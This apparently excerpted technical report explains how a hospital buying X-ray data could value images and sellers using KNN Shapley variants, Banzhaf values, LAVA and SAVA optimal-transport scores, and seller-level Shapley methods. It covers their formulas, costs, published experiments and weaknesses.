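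*On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* traces another problem to small groups. Under the original formula, a distant image with the right label gets a little credit for every query, from groups so small that no closer images displace it. This credit can push a harmful image's value above zero. Of 10,000 sentences from film reviews, 1,452 had negative values, and removing them raised a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%. Also removing 4,548 harmful sentences with positive values raised it to 89.8%. Some of the second gain comes from how the study chose these sentences, which was by looking for ranges of values whose removal improved accuracy.

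The paper's remedy, calibrated KNN Shapley, gives zero to a fixed number of the farthest images for each query and runs the usual calculation on the rest. Across nine datasets, the share of harmful points with positive scores averaged 56% for the original method, 42% for Wang and Jia's version and 10% for the calibrated one. The hospital should therefore not treat zero as the line between good and bad images.

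*Threshold KNN-Shapley* replaces the $K$ nearest images with all the images within a fixed distance of the query. Images outside that distance get no credit for the query. The calculation involves no sorting, so it takes time proportional to $N$. The method is also well suited to privacy protection, which is useful because each score depends on everyone else's data, and a seller could learn about competitors' images from its own scores. The distance needs careful tuning. *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* reports that, with default settings, removing the points with negative scores made the classifier worse on seven of eight datasets, and that the method gave no meaningful results on CIFAR-10.

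### Letting closer images count more

A weighted classifier counts nearer neighbours more heavily. This addresses the caveat about near-copies, but it makes the exact calculation much harder. Jia and colleagues' algorithm for the weighted case takes on the order of $N^K$ steps, or about $8 \times 10^{23}$ for 60,000 images and $K = 5$.

Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024), in *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, reduced this to the order of $N^2$ by rounding the weights to a small number of levels and using a "hard-label" utility, which is 1 if the weighted vote gives the right class and 0 otherwise. Under this utility, an image matters only when adding it changes the outcome of the vote, so the algorithm can count the groups in which that happens. Their weighted scores were better than unweighted ones at finding mislabelled and noisy data and at selecting good data.

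In July 2026, *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) removed another factor of $N$. Its method also covers regression, where the model predicts a number, such as a child's bone age from an X-ray. Regression is difficult because the prediction is a weighted average whose divisor, the total weight, changes from group to group. The algorithm collects the groups whose nearest $K$ images have the same total weight. The divisor is constant within each collection, so the algorithm can add up the utilities without listing the groups. With 100,000 training points and $K = 5$, it took 8.5 seconds per query. At that rate per training point, the hospital's 60,000 images and 100 queries would take under ten minutes.

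The alternative is to estimate the values by sampling random orders. Lyu and Peng gave sampling the same running time as their exact method and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. With 10 query points, $\tau$ fell from 0.93 at 150 training points to 0.34 at 100,000. With 100 query points, it was only 0.64 at the largest size. This is strong evidence that sampling gets the order of individual points wrong in large collections. But sampling did as well as the exact values at finding deliberately corrupted data, and removing the highest- or lowest-scoring points did not distinguish the two methods either. For a hospital that will add up thousands of scores per seller, many of the sampling errors should also cancel.

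Wang and colleagues prove that rounding never reverses the order of two values in their setting, though it can create ties. But in Lyu and Peng's regression tests, rounding the weights to eight levels changed the ranking, with an average $\tau$ of 0.96 against the unrounded version. Lyu and Peng also offer an algorithm that needs no rounding.

Weighting may change the values little when the embeddings have many dimensions. In Jia and colleagues' test on images of dogs and fish, with 2,048-dimensional embeddings, the weighted and unweighted values were close. This is probably because, in so many dimensions, the nearest images are all about equally far from the query and so get similar weights.

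### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages an image's marginal contribution over all possible groups, weighting every group equally. The Shapley value instead weights every group size equally, so very small groups have much more influence. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) gives the first exact algorithm for computing Banzhaf values for nearest-neighbour classifiers. The algorithm takes about $NK^2$ steps per query for an unweighted classifier with a hard-label utility.

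The difference is large for images a little way down the list. With $K = 5$, the thirtieth-nearest image gets a vote only if fewer than five of the 29 closer images are present. Under the Shapley value's weighting, the chance of this is 5 in 30. Under the Banzhaf value's, each closer image is present with probability one half, and the chance is about 1 in 19,000. Banzhaf values are therefore close to zero for all but the nearest images. They are also close to zero when a query already has plenty of neighbours with the right label, because removing any one of them would not change the vote.

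This makes Banzhaf values less sensitive to irrelevant data. Zhang and colleagues added points with random labels far from a small two-dimensional dataset. The Banzhaf values of the original points did not change, but their total Shapley value fell by more than 25% because the random points received part of the credit.

Whether a buyer should prefer this depends on what the scores are for. Zhang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in their datasets and counted how many errors each method found. KNN Shapley with a utility based on vote shares, as in Jia and colleagues' method, did substantially better than hard-label scores of either kind. But changing the labels of the lowest-scoring points improved accuracy more when hard-label scores were used. A mislabelled image surrounded by correct ones is easy to spot and does little damage, because its neighbours outvote it. If a radiologist only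 has time to recheck 50 X-rays, hard-label scores would probably be better for choosing which ones. For selecting good training data, the Shapley and Banzhaf methods performed about equally well.

The table gives the complexity of computing exact values for one query, where $W$ is the number of weight levels after rounding. Lyu and Peng's figures exclude the initial sort.

| Version | Steps per query | Source |
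|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | $N \log N$ | Jia and colleagues |
| Unweighted, corrected for small groups | $N \log N$ | Wang and Jia |
| Fixed distance instead of $K$ | $N$ | *Threshold KNN-Shapley* |
| Weighted, hard label | $WK^2N^2$, later $WK^2N$ | Wang and colleagues, then Lyu and Peng |
| Weighted regression | $N^K$, later $WK^2N$ | Jia and colleagues, then Lyu and Peng |
| Banzhaf, unweighted, hard label | $NK^2$ | Zhang and colleagues |

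### How well the nearest-neighbour model stands in for the real one

All these scores measure how useful an image is to a nearest-neighbour classifier, but the hospital will probably train a neural network. For a buyer who already has a network, Jia and colleagues suggest computing KNN Shapley on the features that feed the network's last layer and choosing $K$ so that the nearest-neighbour classifier is about as accurate as the network. The hospital has no network yet, so it has to use a pretrained embedding.

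One reason for confidence is that nearest-neighbour classifiers do well on good embeddings. Jia and colleagues compared them with logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, on the same features:

| Dataset | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=5$ | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81% | 83% | 80% | 87% |
| ImageNet | 77% | 73% | 84% | 82% |
| Ten million Flickr photographs | 90% | 96% | 98% | 96% |

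This is only indirect support, because two equally accurate models can benefit from different training data. Jia and colleagues also compared the values directly and found that KNN Shapley values correlated with those for logistic regression on Iris, a dataset of measurements from only 150 flowers.

*CS-Shapley* (2022) tested more broadly whether values computed with one classifier are useful for another. It computed Shapley-based values with each of four classifiers, then removed data according to those values and measured the effect on the other three. The values generally transferred, even from simple models to neural ones, and logistic regression worked especially well as the source. Values that worked well on the source classifier also tended to work well on the target. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025), which proposes KNN Shapley as the signal that tells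 buyers what data is worth, cites earlier studies in which a nearest-neighbour classifier performed comparably to the models it replaced.

The evidence from whole datasets is less encouraging. Ghorbani and Zou ranked health centres using K-nearest neighbours and logistic regression, and the two rankings agreed only weakly. Their data were patient records, so the result may not carry over to images with a pretrained embedding, but their test is still the closest of these to what the hospital wants to do. Removing mislabelled points is probably an easier test to pass, because a wrong label is bad for almost any model, whereas two decent datasets can reasonably rank differently under different models.

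Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Local Shapley* that the stand-in can fail completely when the final model works differently. Their method computes Shapley values for the buyer's actual model but considers only the training points likely to affect each prediction. For a nearest-neighbour classifier these are the close neighbours, and for a decision tree they are the examples in the same part of the tree. They tested a mismatch by choosing the relevant points with one type of model and computing the values with another.

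For a weighted nearest-neighbour classifier on images of handwritten digits, the correlation with the full Shapley calculation was 0.84 when the classifier itself chose the points. It was 0.71 when a decision tree chose them, 0.60 with a support vector machine (another standard classifier) and 0.12 with random points. For a graph neural network, which learns from links between examples, the correlation was 0.52 when the network chose the points and about 0.1 with nearest neighbours, no better than with random points. The hospital's problem is slightly different, because these tests always calculated utility with the final model. But the results suggest that nearest neighbours are a poor guide when the final model relies on something other than similarity between inputs.

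Buyers with small models could use Local Shapley directly instead of the stand-in. On the digits, it took 0.9 million model trainings, compared with 1.1 billion for ordinary sampling. Even 0.9 million is feasible only when each training takes a fraction of a second. For deep networks, Yang and colleagues propose treating the nearest neighbours in the embedding as the relevant points, which again assumes that the embedding captures what the network will learn.

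The hospital can test that assumption before it contacts any seller. It could take a public collection of labelled chest X-rays, compute the embeddings, and compare a nearest-neighbour classifier with a network trained on the same images. If the nearest-neighbour classifier is far less accurate, the hospital should try a medical embedding before trusting the scores. It could also divide the public collection into mock sellers, rank them with KNN Shapley, and check whether training on the top-ranked seller's images produces the best network.

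## Computing LAVA scores from an optimal transport distance

LAVA measures how far the sellers' data is from the query set, then scores each image by how much it adds to that distance. It needs no stand-in model, and Just and colleagues designed it for buyers who have to value data before choosing a learning algorithm.

### Moving one dataset onto another

The distance comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics. *DUPRE* (2025), a paper on predicting the utility of data, traces the field to the French mathematician Gaspard Monge, who in the 18th century looked for the cheapest way to move soil.

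To compare two datasets, imagine that each contains one unit of soil, shared equally among its points. With $N$ training points, each holds $1/N$ of the soil. With $M$ query points, each has room for $1/M$. Moving soil from one point to another costs the amount moved times the distance. A transport plan lists the amount $\pi_{ij}$ that goes from each training point $i$ to each query point $j$, and it has to empty every training point and fill every query point. The optimal transport distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

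$$W = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, C_{ij}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the cost of moving one unit from $i$ to $j$. Suppose there are two training points, at positions 0 and 10 on a line, and three query points, at 0, 1 and 2. There are no labels, and the cost is the distance along the line. Each training point holds 1/2 and each query point needs 1/3, so the cheapest plan splits some of the soil:

| Training point | To query point 0 | To query point 1 | To query point 2 |
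|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, distance 0 | 1/6, distance 1 | none |
| 10 | none | 1/6, distance 9 | 1/3, distance 8 |

The total cost is 0 + 1/6 + 9/6 + 8/3 = 13/3, or about 4.33.

### Adding the labels

X-rays also have labels, and there is no obvious distance between "pneumonia" and "healthy". LAVA uses a solution that Alvarez-Melis and Fusi proposed in 2020. It collects all the seller images with one label and all the query images with another, and takes the optimal transport distance between the two groups as the distance between the labels. The cost of moving a training example $(x_t, y_t)$ to a query example $(x_q, y_q)$ is then

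$$C = d(x_t, x_q) + c \cdot W_d\big(\text{training images labelled } y_t,\ \text{query images labelled } y_q\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between embeddings and $c$ sets the weight of the labels.

Suppose that $c$ is 1, and that embedding distances and label distances are both about 1 within a condition and 5 between conditions. Moving a correctly labelled pneumonia X-ray to a pneumonia query image has a transport cost of 1 + 1 = 2. If a seller has mislabelled a healthy chest X-ray as pneumonia, the cost is 6 for either kind of query image, because healthy query images look similar but have a different label (1 + 5), and pneumonia query images have the same label but look different (5 + 1).

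Just and colleagues tested different weights for the two terms on photographs, 25% of which had wrong labels. Equal weights worked best for detecting the wrong labels. Detection got worse as they raised the weight on either term, and with 100 times the weight on the embeddings, it was about as good as random guessing.

### How the distance relates to a model's error

Just and colleagues justify the distance with an upper bound on a model's error on the query data. For two classes, with labels and predictions between 0 and 1, it is

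$$\text{query error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + k\,\ell\,W + 2k\delta$$

The bound needs three assumptions. The first two are smoothness (Lipschitz) assumptions. The error measure can change by at most $k$ per unit change in the label or the prediction, and the model's prediction can change by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance between inputs. The third is that training and query labels mostly agree for similar images. Here $\delta$ is the probability that a random training image and a random query image are close together but have different labels, when their classes are paired in the proportions in which the best transport plan matches them.

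If the error measure is the absolute difference between label and prediction, $k$ is 1 and the error cannot exceed 1. The leftover term is then $2\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound allows 20 percentage points of extra error even at a distance of zero, and with $\delta = 0.5$ the bound is at least 1, so it is uninformative. The middle term can also make the bound useless. In one of Just and colleagues' tests, the distance between two sets of 5,000 examples was 195.64, so the bound is below 1 only if $\ell$ is under about 0.005, meaning the model's predictions hardly change between inputs.

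The label distance also ignores the names of the classes. Suppose a seller's images are just like the hospital's, but the seller has swapped "pneumonia" and "healthy" throughout. The seller's "healthy" group matches the hospital's pneumonia group perfectly, so the distance is zero. Yet a model that learned these labels would get every query image wrong. The leftover term in the inequality would have to cover the whole error, and it does if $\delta$ counts every pair with different labels. But the published definition counts only close pairs. If the images within each class are spread out, there may be very few of these, in which case the inequality fails. The mistake is in a step of the proof that treats a function of two points as two separate functions of one point each. The hospital can guard against swapped labels by checking that each seller's pneumonia group is closer to its own pneumonia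 group than to its healthy one.

The label distance also explains the reversal that Mai and colleagues found when training labels meant "not a truck" and query labels meant "truck". They show that, with $V$ equally common classes and a simplified label distance, the label term in effect has the weight

$$\frac{V\eta - 1}{V - 1}$$

where $\eta$ is the share of training labels that name the image's true class. With ten classes the weight is 1/6 at $\eta = 25\%$, zero at 10%, and negative below that.

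Even a valid upper bound does not guarantee that data from a seller at a smaller distance will train a better model. Just and colleagues mislabelled up to 15% of three image datasets and found that accuracy fell as the distance grew, but sellers' data differs in many ways besides the share of wrong labels.

### From the distance to a score for each point

A transport problem can also be written as a pricing problem, called its dual. The dual can be pictured as a haulage firm that charges $f_i$ per unit collected from training point $i$ and $g_j$ per unit delivered to query point $j$. Customers will not pay more than the cost $C_{ij}$ of moving the soil themselves, so $f_i + g_j \le C_{ij}$. The most the firm can earn equals the cost of the cheapest transport plan.

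In the example, the best collection prices are 0 for the training point at 0 and 8 for the one at 10. The best delivery prices are 0, 1 and 0. The firm earns 8 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/3 = 13/3, which equals the distance calculated earlier.

The price $f_i$ shows how fast the distance grows as point $i$ gets more weight. However, the firm could add 5 to every collection price and take 5 off every delivery price without changing its income, so only the differences between the $f_i$ have a meaning. Just and colleagues therefore subtract the average price of the other training points. They call the result the calibrated gradient:

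$$\text{gradient}_i = f_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} f_j \qquad\qquad \text{score}_i = -\,\text{gradient}_i$$

The gradient is the rate at which the distance changes when point $i$ gains weight and the others lose it equally. A positive gradient means that giving the point more weight moves the training data further from the query set, so LAVA flips the sign to give good points high scores. In the example, the gradients are 0 − 8 = −8 for the point at 0 and 8 − 0 = 8 for the point at 10, so the scores are +8 and −8. Some papers keep the gradient's original sign. Li and colleagues, for example, use the same gradient in a marketplace for models and treat points with higher values as noisier, so a buyer needs to know which convention a paper uses before ranking points.

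The scores in one run always sum to zero. Each $f_j$ appears once with weight 1 in its own gradient and $N-1$ times with weight $-1/(N-1)$ in the others, so the terms cancel. A score therefore only compares a point with the others in the same run. If the two training points were at 100 and 110 instead, both would be useless, but their scores would be +10 and −10. The point at 100 would score higher than the original point at 0, which sits exactly on a query point. This also affects averages of the scores by seller.

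### Where the scores are inaccurate

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can be inaccurate when a buyer adds or removes a whole image. In the example, each point holds 1/2 of the soil, and the gradient is exact only until 1/6 has moved. Removing the point at 10 means moving the full 1/2. The gradient predicts that the distance will fall by 4, to 1/3, but the distance actually falls to 1.

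Just and colleagues found that the exact range was usually 5% to 25% of a point's weight, whatever the size of the dataset. They also varied the weights of two CIFAR-10 images from zero to twice their original value. The predicted change in distance stayed close to the true change, with small errors at the extremes.

Zhu and colleagues are more critical. They compared LAVA's ranking with the ranking from removing each point and recomputing the distance, and only 60 of the top 100 points were the same. KAIROS, their own method, agreed on 99, presumably because its distance has a simple formula for the effect of one point. This fairly tests how well LAVA approximates its own target, but it does not show which ranking would lead to a better model.

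Zhu and colleagues also point out that the dual prices may not be unique. Without the query point at 1, the point at 0 in the example goes entirely to the query point at 0, and the point at 10 goes entirely to the query point at 2. Any price from 6 to 10 for the far point is then optimal, and subtracting the average doesn't determine which price to use. Adding weight to the far point would raise the distance by 10 per unit, but removing weight would lower it by only 6 per unit. The same ambiguity usually arises when the number of training images is a multiple of the number of query images, as with the hospital's 60,000 and 100, because the best plan then doesn't need to split any image.

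Mai and colleagues raise a different problem. The score combines how typical an image is of the query set with whether its label fits, so a typical image with a wrong label can score the same as an unusual image with a correct one. A hospital might want to discard the first and keep the second. Mai and colleagues instead compare an image's price under its given label with its price under the best other label. This separates the two effects, but they found that the transport calculation added almost nothing to the detection of wrong labels, because setting all the query-side prices to zero barely changed the results.

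### Running LAVA on real data

A full run has five steps:

1. Pass every training and query image through a network to get its embedding.
2. Compute the transport distance between each training class and each query class.
3. Combine embedding distances and label distances into a table of costs, with a row for each training image and a column for each query image.
4. Solve the transport problem and read off the price $f_i$ of each training image.
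5. Subtract the average price of the other images and flip the sign.

Solving step 4 exactly takes too long for large datasets, so LAVA adds a penalty to the cost of each plan. The penalty is $\varepsilon$ times a measure of how far the plan is from spreading every image evenly over all the query images. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this version quickly by alternately rescaling the plan's rows and columns until they have the required totals. The resulting plan is slightly more spread out than the exact one, and only one set of price differences is possible. In the ambiguous example, the far point's price is 8, halfway between 6 and 10.

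Just and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and gave a theorem for recovering the exact differences between scores from the approximate solution. In *SAVA*, Kessler, Le and Nguyen (2024) found that the proof ignored the rule that a plan cannot move negative amounts and used the wrong formula for the penalty. Their corrected theorem contains a term from the exact problem, which a buyer who has run only Sinkhorn does not have. The approximate ranking may still be good, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it matches the exact one.

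Just and colleagues describe the network in step 1 as trained on the query set, but Mai and colleagues report that the one released for CIFAR-10 had learned from the correct labels of the training images and classifies 99.87% of them correctly. If the published experiments used that network, its embeddings already contained most of the information needed to spot a wrong label. The hospital would not have such a network, because it does not know the correct labels of the sellers' images.

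### SAVA and large datasets

Memory is the main limit on LAVA. Kessler and colleagues calculate that a cost table for 100,000 training images and 100,000 query images takes at least 74 GB, and that a million of each would take 7,450 GB. The hospital's table, with 60,000 rows and 100 columns, would take about 50 MB, so the hospital can use LAVA without modification.

SAVA is for buyers with far more data. It splits the training and query sets into batches, of 1,024 images by default, and solves a small transport problem between each training batch and each query batch. It then solves one more transport problem in which the batches are the points and the distances from the first step are the costs. An image's score is the sum of its gradients against each query batch, weighted by the transport plan between batches. SAVA is about as fast as LAVA because it computes the distances between classes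 only once.

The scores in each small problem sum to zero, so the scores within every training batch do too. If a batch contained only one seller's images, their average score would be zero however good they were, so a buyer comparing sellers should mix the sellers' images at random across batches.

Kessler and colleagues tested SAVA on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, 30% noisy images, or 10% of images altered by one of two kinds of attack. On graphics cards with 12 GB of memory, LAVA ran out of memory on the full 50,000 images, while SAVA still found the corrupted ones. KNN Shapley also ran on the full dataset and did well on wrong labels, but it found fewer noisy images and did poorly on one of the attacks.

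Kessler and colleagues also tested SAVA on Clothing1M, a collection of more than a million clothing photographs from the web with unreliable labels. A network trained on all of it reached 67.6% accuracy. Removing low-scoring images with SAVA raised this to 70.0%, the best of the methods they compared. This test is more realistic than one with artificial noise because the errors were already in the data. However, a buyer would need a lot of clean data to repeat it, since they trained their embedding network on a separate clean set of 47,570 images.

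*TimeLAVA* (2026) adapts LAVA to time series, such as heart-rate recordings. It cuts each series into segments and measures the distance between segments after a wavelet transform, which describes a signal at several time scales.

### How well LAVA finds bad data

In each of their main tests on CIFAR-10, Just and colleagues damaged some of the 50,000 training images, ranked all 50,000 by score, and checked how many of the damaged ones were near the bottom.

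| Damage | Images affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small square pattern added and label changed to "airplane" (a backdoor attack) | 5% | At least 80% were in the lowest-scoring 20% |
| Frog photographs blended with a photograph of a cat, labels unchanged | 0.1% | 80% were in the lowest-scoring 22% |
| Strong random noise added to the image | 25% | All were in the lowest-scoring 30% |
| Label changed at random | 25% | LAVA found more than any other method tested |

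The backdoor teaches a model to classify any image with the square pattern as an airplane. The altered images get low scores because they do not look like real airplanes and their label no longer fits. In the test with random labels, the model stayed accurate even after 20,000 low-scoring images were removed.

A fifth test measured how well LAVA detects irrelevant images. Just and colleagues dropped one class from the task and spread its images equally over the other nine, so each class held about 5,000 of its own images and 556 irrelevant ones. Picking at random would have found 10% irrelevant images. When they hid deer among the trucks, 94% of the first 500 images that LAVA flagged were deer. When they hid cats among the dogs, only about 45% were cats. That is still much better than chance, but it shows that LAVA depends on how far apart the two kinds of image are in the embedding. For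 the hospital, X-rays of one lung condition mixed in with those of a similar condition would be harder to detect than X-rays of knees.

LAVA also did better than KNN Shapley on a dataset of German traffic signs in which 5% of the images had a backdoor. All 1,764 altered images were among the 5,000 that LAVA scored lowest, while finding them all with KNN Shapley required checking about 11,000 of its lowest-scoring images. LAVA was also faster, scoring the 100,000 photographs in under two hours, while KNN Shapley took 4 hours 21 minutes.

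LAVA did less well in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which used only 300 query examples. On two image datasets and two text datasets, it was fairly good at finding noisy features in some cases but poor at finding wrong labels. KAIROS was best in six of the eight tests. On one image dataset, removing the lowest-scored data improved the model's accuracy when the scores came from KAIROS or KNN Shapley, but not when they came from LAVA.

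All these experiments test whether LAVA can find bad points, which is a different task from ranking sellers. On CIFAR-10, the undamaged training images came from the same source as the query images, so the damaged ones stood out. The sellers may all have clean, correctly labelled X-rays that differ from the hospital's in patient age, scanner type or the mix of conditions. A method could detect every noisy image and still misrank these sellers.

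The distance also doesn't directly account for how much data a seller has. Just and colleagues copied a set of 5,000 examples up to five times, and the distance to the query set stayed almost the same. They present this as an advantage, since a seller gains nothing by submitting copies. But the distance depends only on the proportions of different kinds of data, so 500 and 5,000 X-rays from the same clinic can have nearly the same distance to the query set, even though the larger collection would usually train a much better model.

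## From point scores to a ranking of sellers

KNN Shapley and LAVA score single images, but the hospital has to choose between sellers, so it needs one score for each seller. It can run the method separately on each seller's images (separate scoring) or once on all the sellers' images together (pooled scoring). It can then add up or average the scores of each seller's images. Alternatively, it can skip the image scores and compute a Shapley value with whole sellers as the players. These choices matter because one of the combinations gives every seller the same score.

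### Scoring each seller separately

Suppose the hospital runs KNN Shapley twelve times, each time with one seller's images as the whole training set. The values in a run sum to the utility of the full training set, a property that Jia and colleagues call group rationality. If seller $j$ has a dataset $D_j$ of $n_j$ images, their mean value is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \in D_j} s_i = \frac{v(D_j)}{n_j}$$

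Here $v(D_j)$ is the share of correct labels among the $K$ nearest images, averaged over the reference examples. The hospital could get the same number without computing any Shapley values, by running an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier on the seller's data and dividing by $n_j$.

The result is informative only if the reference examples are the hospital's own query images. If they come from the seller, the score measures how well the seller's images predict one another's labels. A seller with only images of healthy chests would get a perfect utility of 1, yet a model trained on its data could not detect COVID-19. Lu, Amiri and Raskar tested KNN Shapley and LAVA as baselines with reference examples from the seller, using 20% of each seller's data for training and the other 80% for validation.

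Even with the right query images, dividing by $n_j$ distorts the ranking when sellers differ in size. A seller with 500 images and a utility of 0.7 gets a mean of 0.0014. A seller with 5,000 images and a utility of 0.9 gets 0.00018, about an eighth as much, although its data works better. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) notes that the Shapley value of a single point typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset. Adding the values avoids the problem, because the sum is $v(D_j)$, the utility of a nearest-neighbour classifier that has only this seller's data.

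LAVA can't rank sellers whose data is scored separately, because the scores in one run always sum to zero. The mean score of a seller's images is therefore exactly zero, whatever the images are. A computer will usually print tiny nonzero means, but the differences between them are only rounding errors. Averaging over the reference examples doesn't help, because Just and colleagues calibrate those examples' gradients in the same way. This explains why the correlations that Lu, Amiri and Raskar report between LAVA scores and test accuracy all lie between −0.03 and 0.02.

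### Two ways to rank sellers with LAVA

The hospital can still use LAVA if it pools the sellers or ranks them by the transport distance itself. The small example from the previous section shows how. The query points are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Seller A has points at 0 and 10, and seller B has points at 100 and 110, far from all the query points.

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate LAVA scores | +8 and −8 | +10 and −10 |
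| Mean of separate scores | 0 | 0 |
| Transport distance to the query set | 4.33 | 104 |
| Pooled LAVA scores | +73.3 and +60 | −60 and −73.3 |
| Mean of pooled scores | +66.7 | −66.7 |

Ranking sellers by distance takes one transport calculation per seller. It is justified by Just and colleagues' bound on a model's error, which has the weaknesses already described.

The two rankings can disagree. Suppose half of the hospital's query images show pneumonia, but 90% of the pooled images show healthy chests. One seller has only pneumonia images, and another has only healthy chests. Measured separately, both sellers are far from the query set, because half of each seller's images must be matched to query images of the other kind. In the pooled run, the pneumonia seller scores well and the healthy-chest seller scores badly, because giving more weight to pneumonia images would correct the imbalance.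 The distance is the better guide if the hospital will train on one seller's data alone. The pooled mean shows which sellers have the kind of data the pool has too little of, and it can change whenever a seller joins or leaves.

### What the sum, the mean and the seller-level value reward

In a pooled run, a seller's KNN Shapley score can be either the sum or the mean of its images' values, but the two can give very different rankings. Suppose there is one query image, $K$ is 1, and all the sellers' images have the right label. Seller P has one image and seller Q has nine. The ten values are equal and sum to 1, so each image gets 0.1. The sum gives P 0.1 and Q 0.9, while the mean gives both 0.1. If the sellers are the players instead of the images, either one alone has a utility of 1, so whoever joins first gets all the credit. Each seller is first half the time, so each gets 0.5.

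| | Seller P (1 image) | Seller Q (9 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of point values | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mean of point values | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Seller-level Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding up the scores of a seller's points favors sellers with more data. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) splits this sum into two parts. The first is a share of the total utility proportional to the seller's number of points. The second is positive or negative, depending on how the utility changes, on average, when one of the seller's points replaces somebody else's in a training set. A large seller therefore ranks above smaller ones unless its data is clearly worse.

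The mean score reflects the typical quality of a seller's data, so offering more data can lower a seller's rank. Suppose one seller has 100 excellent X-rays, and another has the same 100 plus 4,900 decent ones. The second seller will have a lower mean, although its collection contains everything in the first. The mean is a good guide if the hospital pays per image and would get a random selection from the seller's collection.

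The seller-level value rewards what a dataset adds as a whole. *DU-Shapley* (Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues, 2023) argues that datasets should be valued this way and that adding up point values is naive. In its example, a task needs two different data points, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the utility is 1 if the data includes both and 0 otherwise. Three sellers hold $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_2\}$. The seller-level values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the spare copy of $x_2$ adds nothing to the third seller's value. The sums of the point values are 3/4, 1/12 and 1/6, which makes the third seller worth twice as much as the second, even though the two are interchangeable.

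Lee and colleagues object to seller-level values because they depend on how everybody else's data is grouped. If seller Q's nine images belonged to nine separate clinics, seller P's value would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, although the data would be the same. They therefore add faithfulness to the usual Shapley properties, meaning that a group's value must not change when other people's data is regrouped. They prove that summing the point values is the only rule that meets all the conditions. Faithfulness also removes an incentive for sellers to split their accounts.

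Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different jobs. When contributors share a payment, it seems unfair for one hospital's income to depend on whether its neighbours have merged, which favours the sum. A buyer who must take or leave whole datasets, as the hospital must, wants to know what each one adds, and Garrido-Lucero and colleagues are right that a spare copy adds nothing.

### Exact seller-level values for nearest neighbours

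Jia and colleagues show how to compute seller-level values for a nearest-neighbour classifier. With $K = 1$, only each seller's closest image to a given query can matter. The hospital can therefore run the usual calculation for that query on a list with one image per seller, which takes about $M \log M$ steps for $M$ sellers. If three sellers' closest images, ordered from nearest to farthest, have right, wrong and right labels, the sellers' values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3.

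With a larger $K$, the nearest $K$ images can come from up to $K$ different sellers, so the number of possible lists of nearest images and the amount of computation both grow roughly as $M^K$. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the exact method slowed quickly as the number of sellers or $K$ increased. They recommend sampling random orders when both are large. Their sampling method keeps a running list of the $K$ nearest images and recalculates the utility only when the list changes. With the total number of images fixed, the method's running time barely depended on the number of sellers.

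The hospital can try every group of sellers, so it needs neither method. Its twelve sellers form only 4,096 groups, compared with $12^5$, or about 249,000, for the $M^K$ approach with $K = 5$, and a nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training. For each query, the hospital finds the five closest images from each seller, then looks up the closest five within each group. For 100 queries, that is about 410,000 lookups in lists of at most 60 images, which is a small computation. Trying every group remains the faster option until there are roughly two dozen sellers.

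The utility assigned to an empty group affects the sellers' values. Suppose one of the twelve sellers offers 5,000 knee X-rays with random "pneumonia" and "healthy" labels, and each of the others offers 5,000 chest X-rays. The knee images are far from every query image, so this seller changes nothing once another seller has joined. But when it joins first, the utility rises from zero to about 0.5, because random labels are right half the time. That happens in one order out of twelve, so the seller gets about 0.04. The twelve values sum to at most 1, so they average at most 0.083, and the useless seller gets at least half the average. Adding up its point values also gives about 0.04. The hospital should use Wang and Jia's version of the utility here, which gives an empty group the accuracy of a random guess and reduces the knee seller's seller-level value to about zero.

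### DU-Shapley for other models

If the model needs training, computing exact Shapley values for twelve sellers takes 4,095 training runs. DU-Shapley, which Garrido-Lucero and colleagues developed for this problem, takes fewer than 300.

The method replaces groups of sellers with random samples of their images. If the sellers' data is similar, a group's utility depends mainly on how many images it has. Because the Shapley value weights all group sizes equally, that number is spread almost evenly between zero and the total. DU-Shapley therefore mixes all the other sellers' images together, draws random samples of evenly spaced sizes, and measures how much seller $i$'s dataset $D_i$ adds to each:

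$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\Big[v(R_k \cup D_i) - v(R_k)\Big]$$

Here $R_k$ is a random sample of $k\mu$ images, where $\mu$ is the average size of the other sellers' datasets.

Garrido-Lucero and colleagues prove a bound on the error for the case where all sellers draw their data from the same distribution:

$$|\phi_i - \psi_i| \le \frac{\kappa}{(M-1)\mu^2}\Big(\sigma^2\big(1+\ln(M-1)\big) + \zeta\Big)$$

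In this formula, $\phi_i$ is the exact value, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the other sellers' dataset sizes, $\zeta$ grows when some sellers' datasets are much larger or smaller than the rest, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on how utility grows with data. The proof assumes that utility rises smoothly as data is added. If the other sellers' datasets are all the same size, the bound is zero. Garrido-Lucero and colleagues warn that the method may work poorly when a few sellers have much more data than the others.

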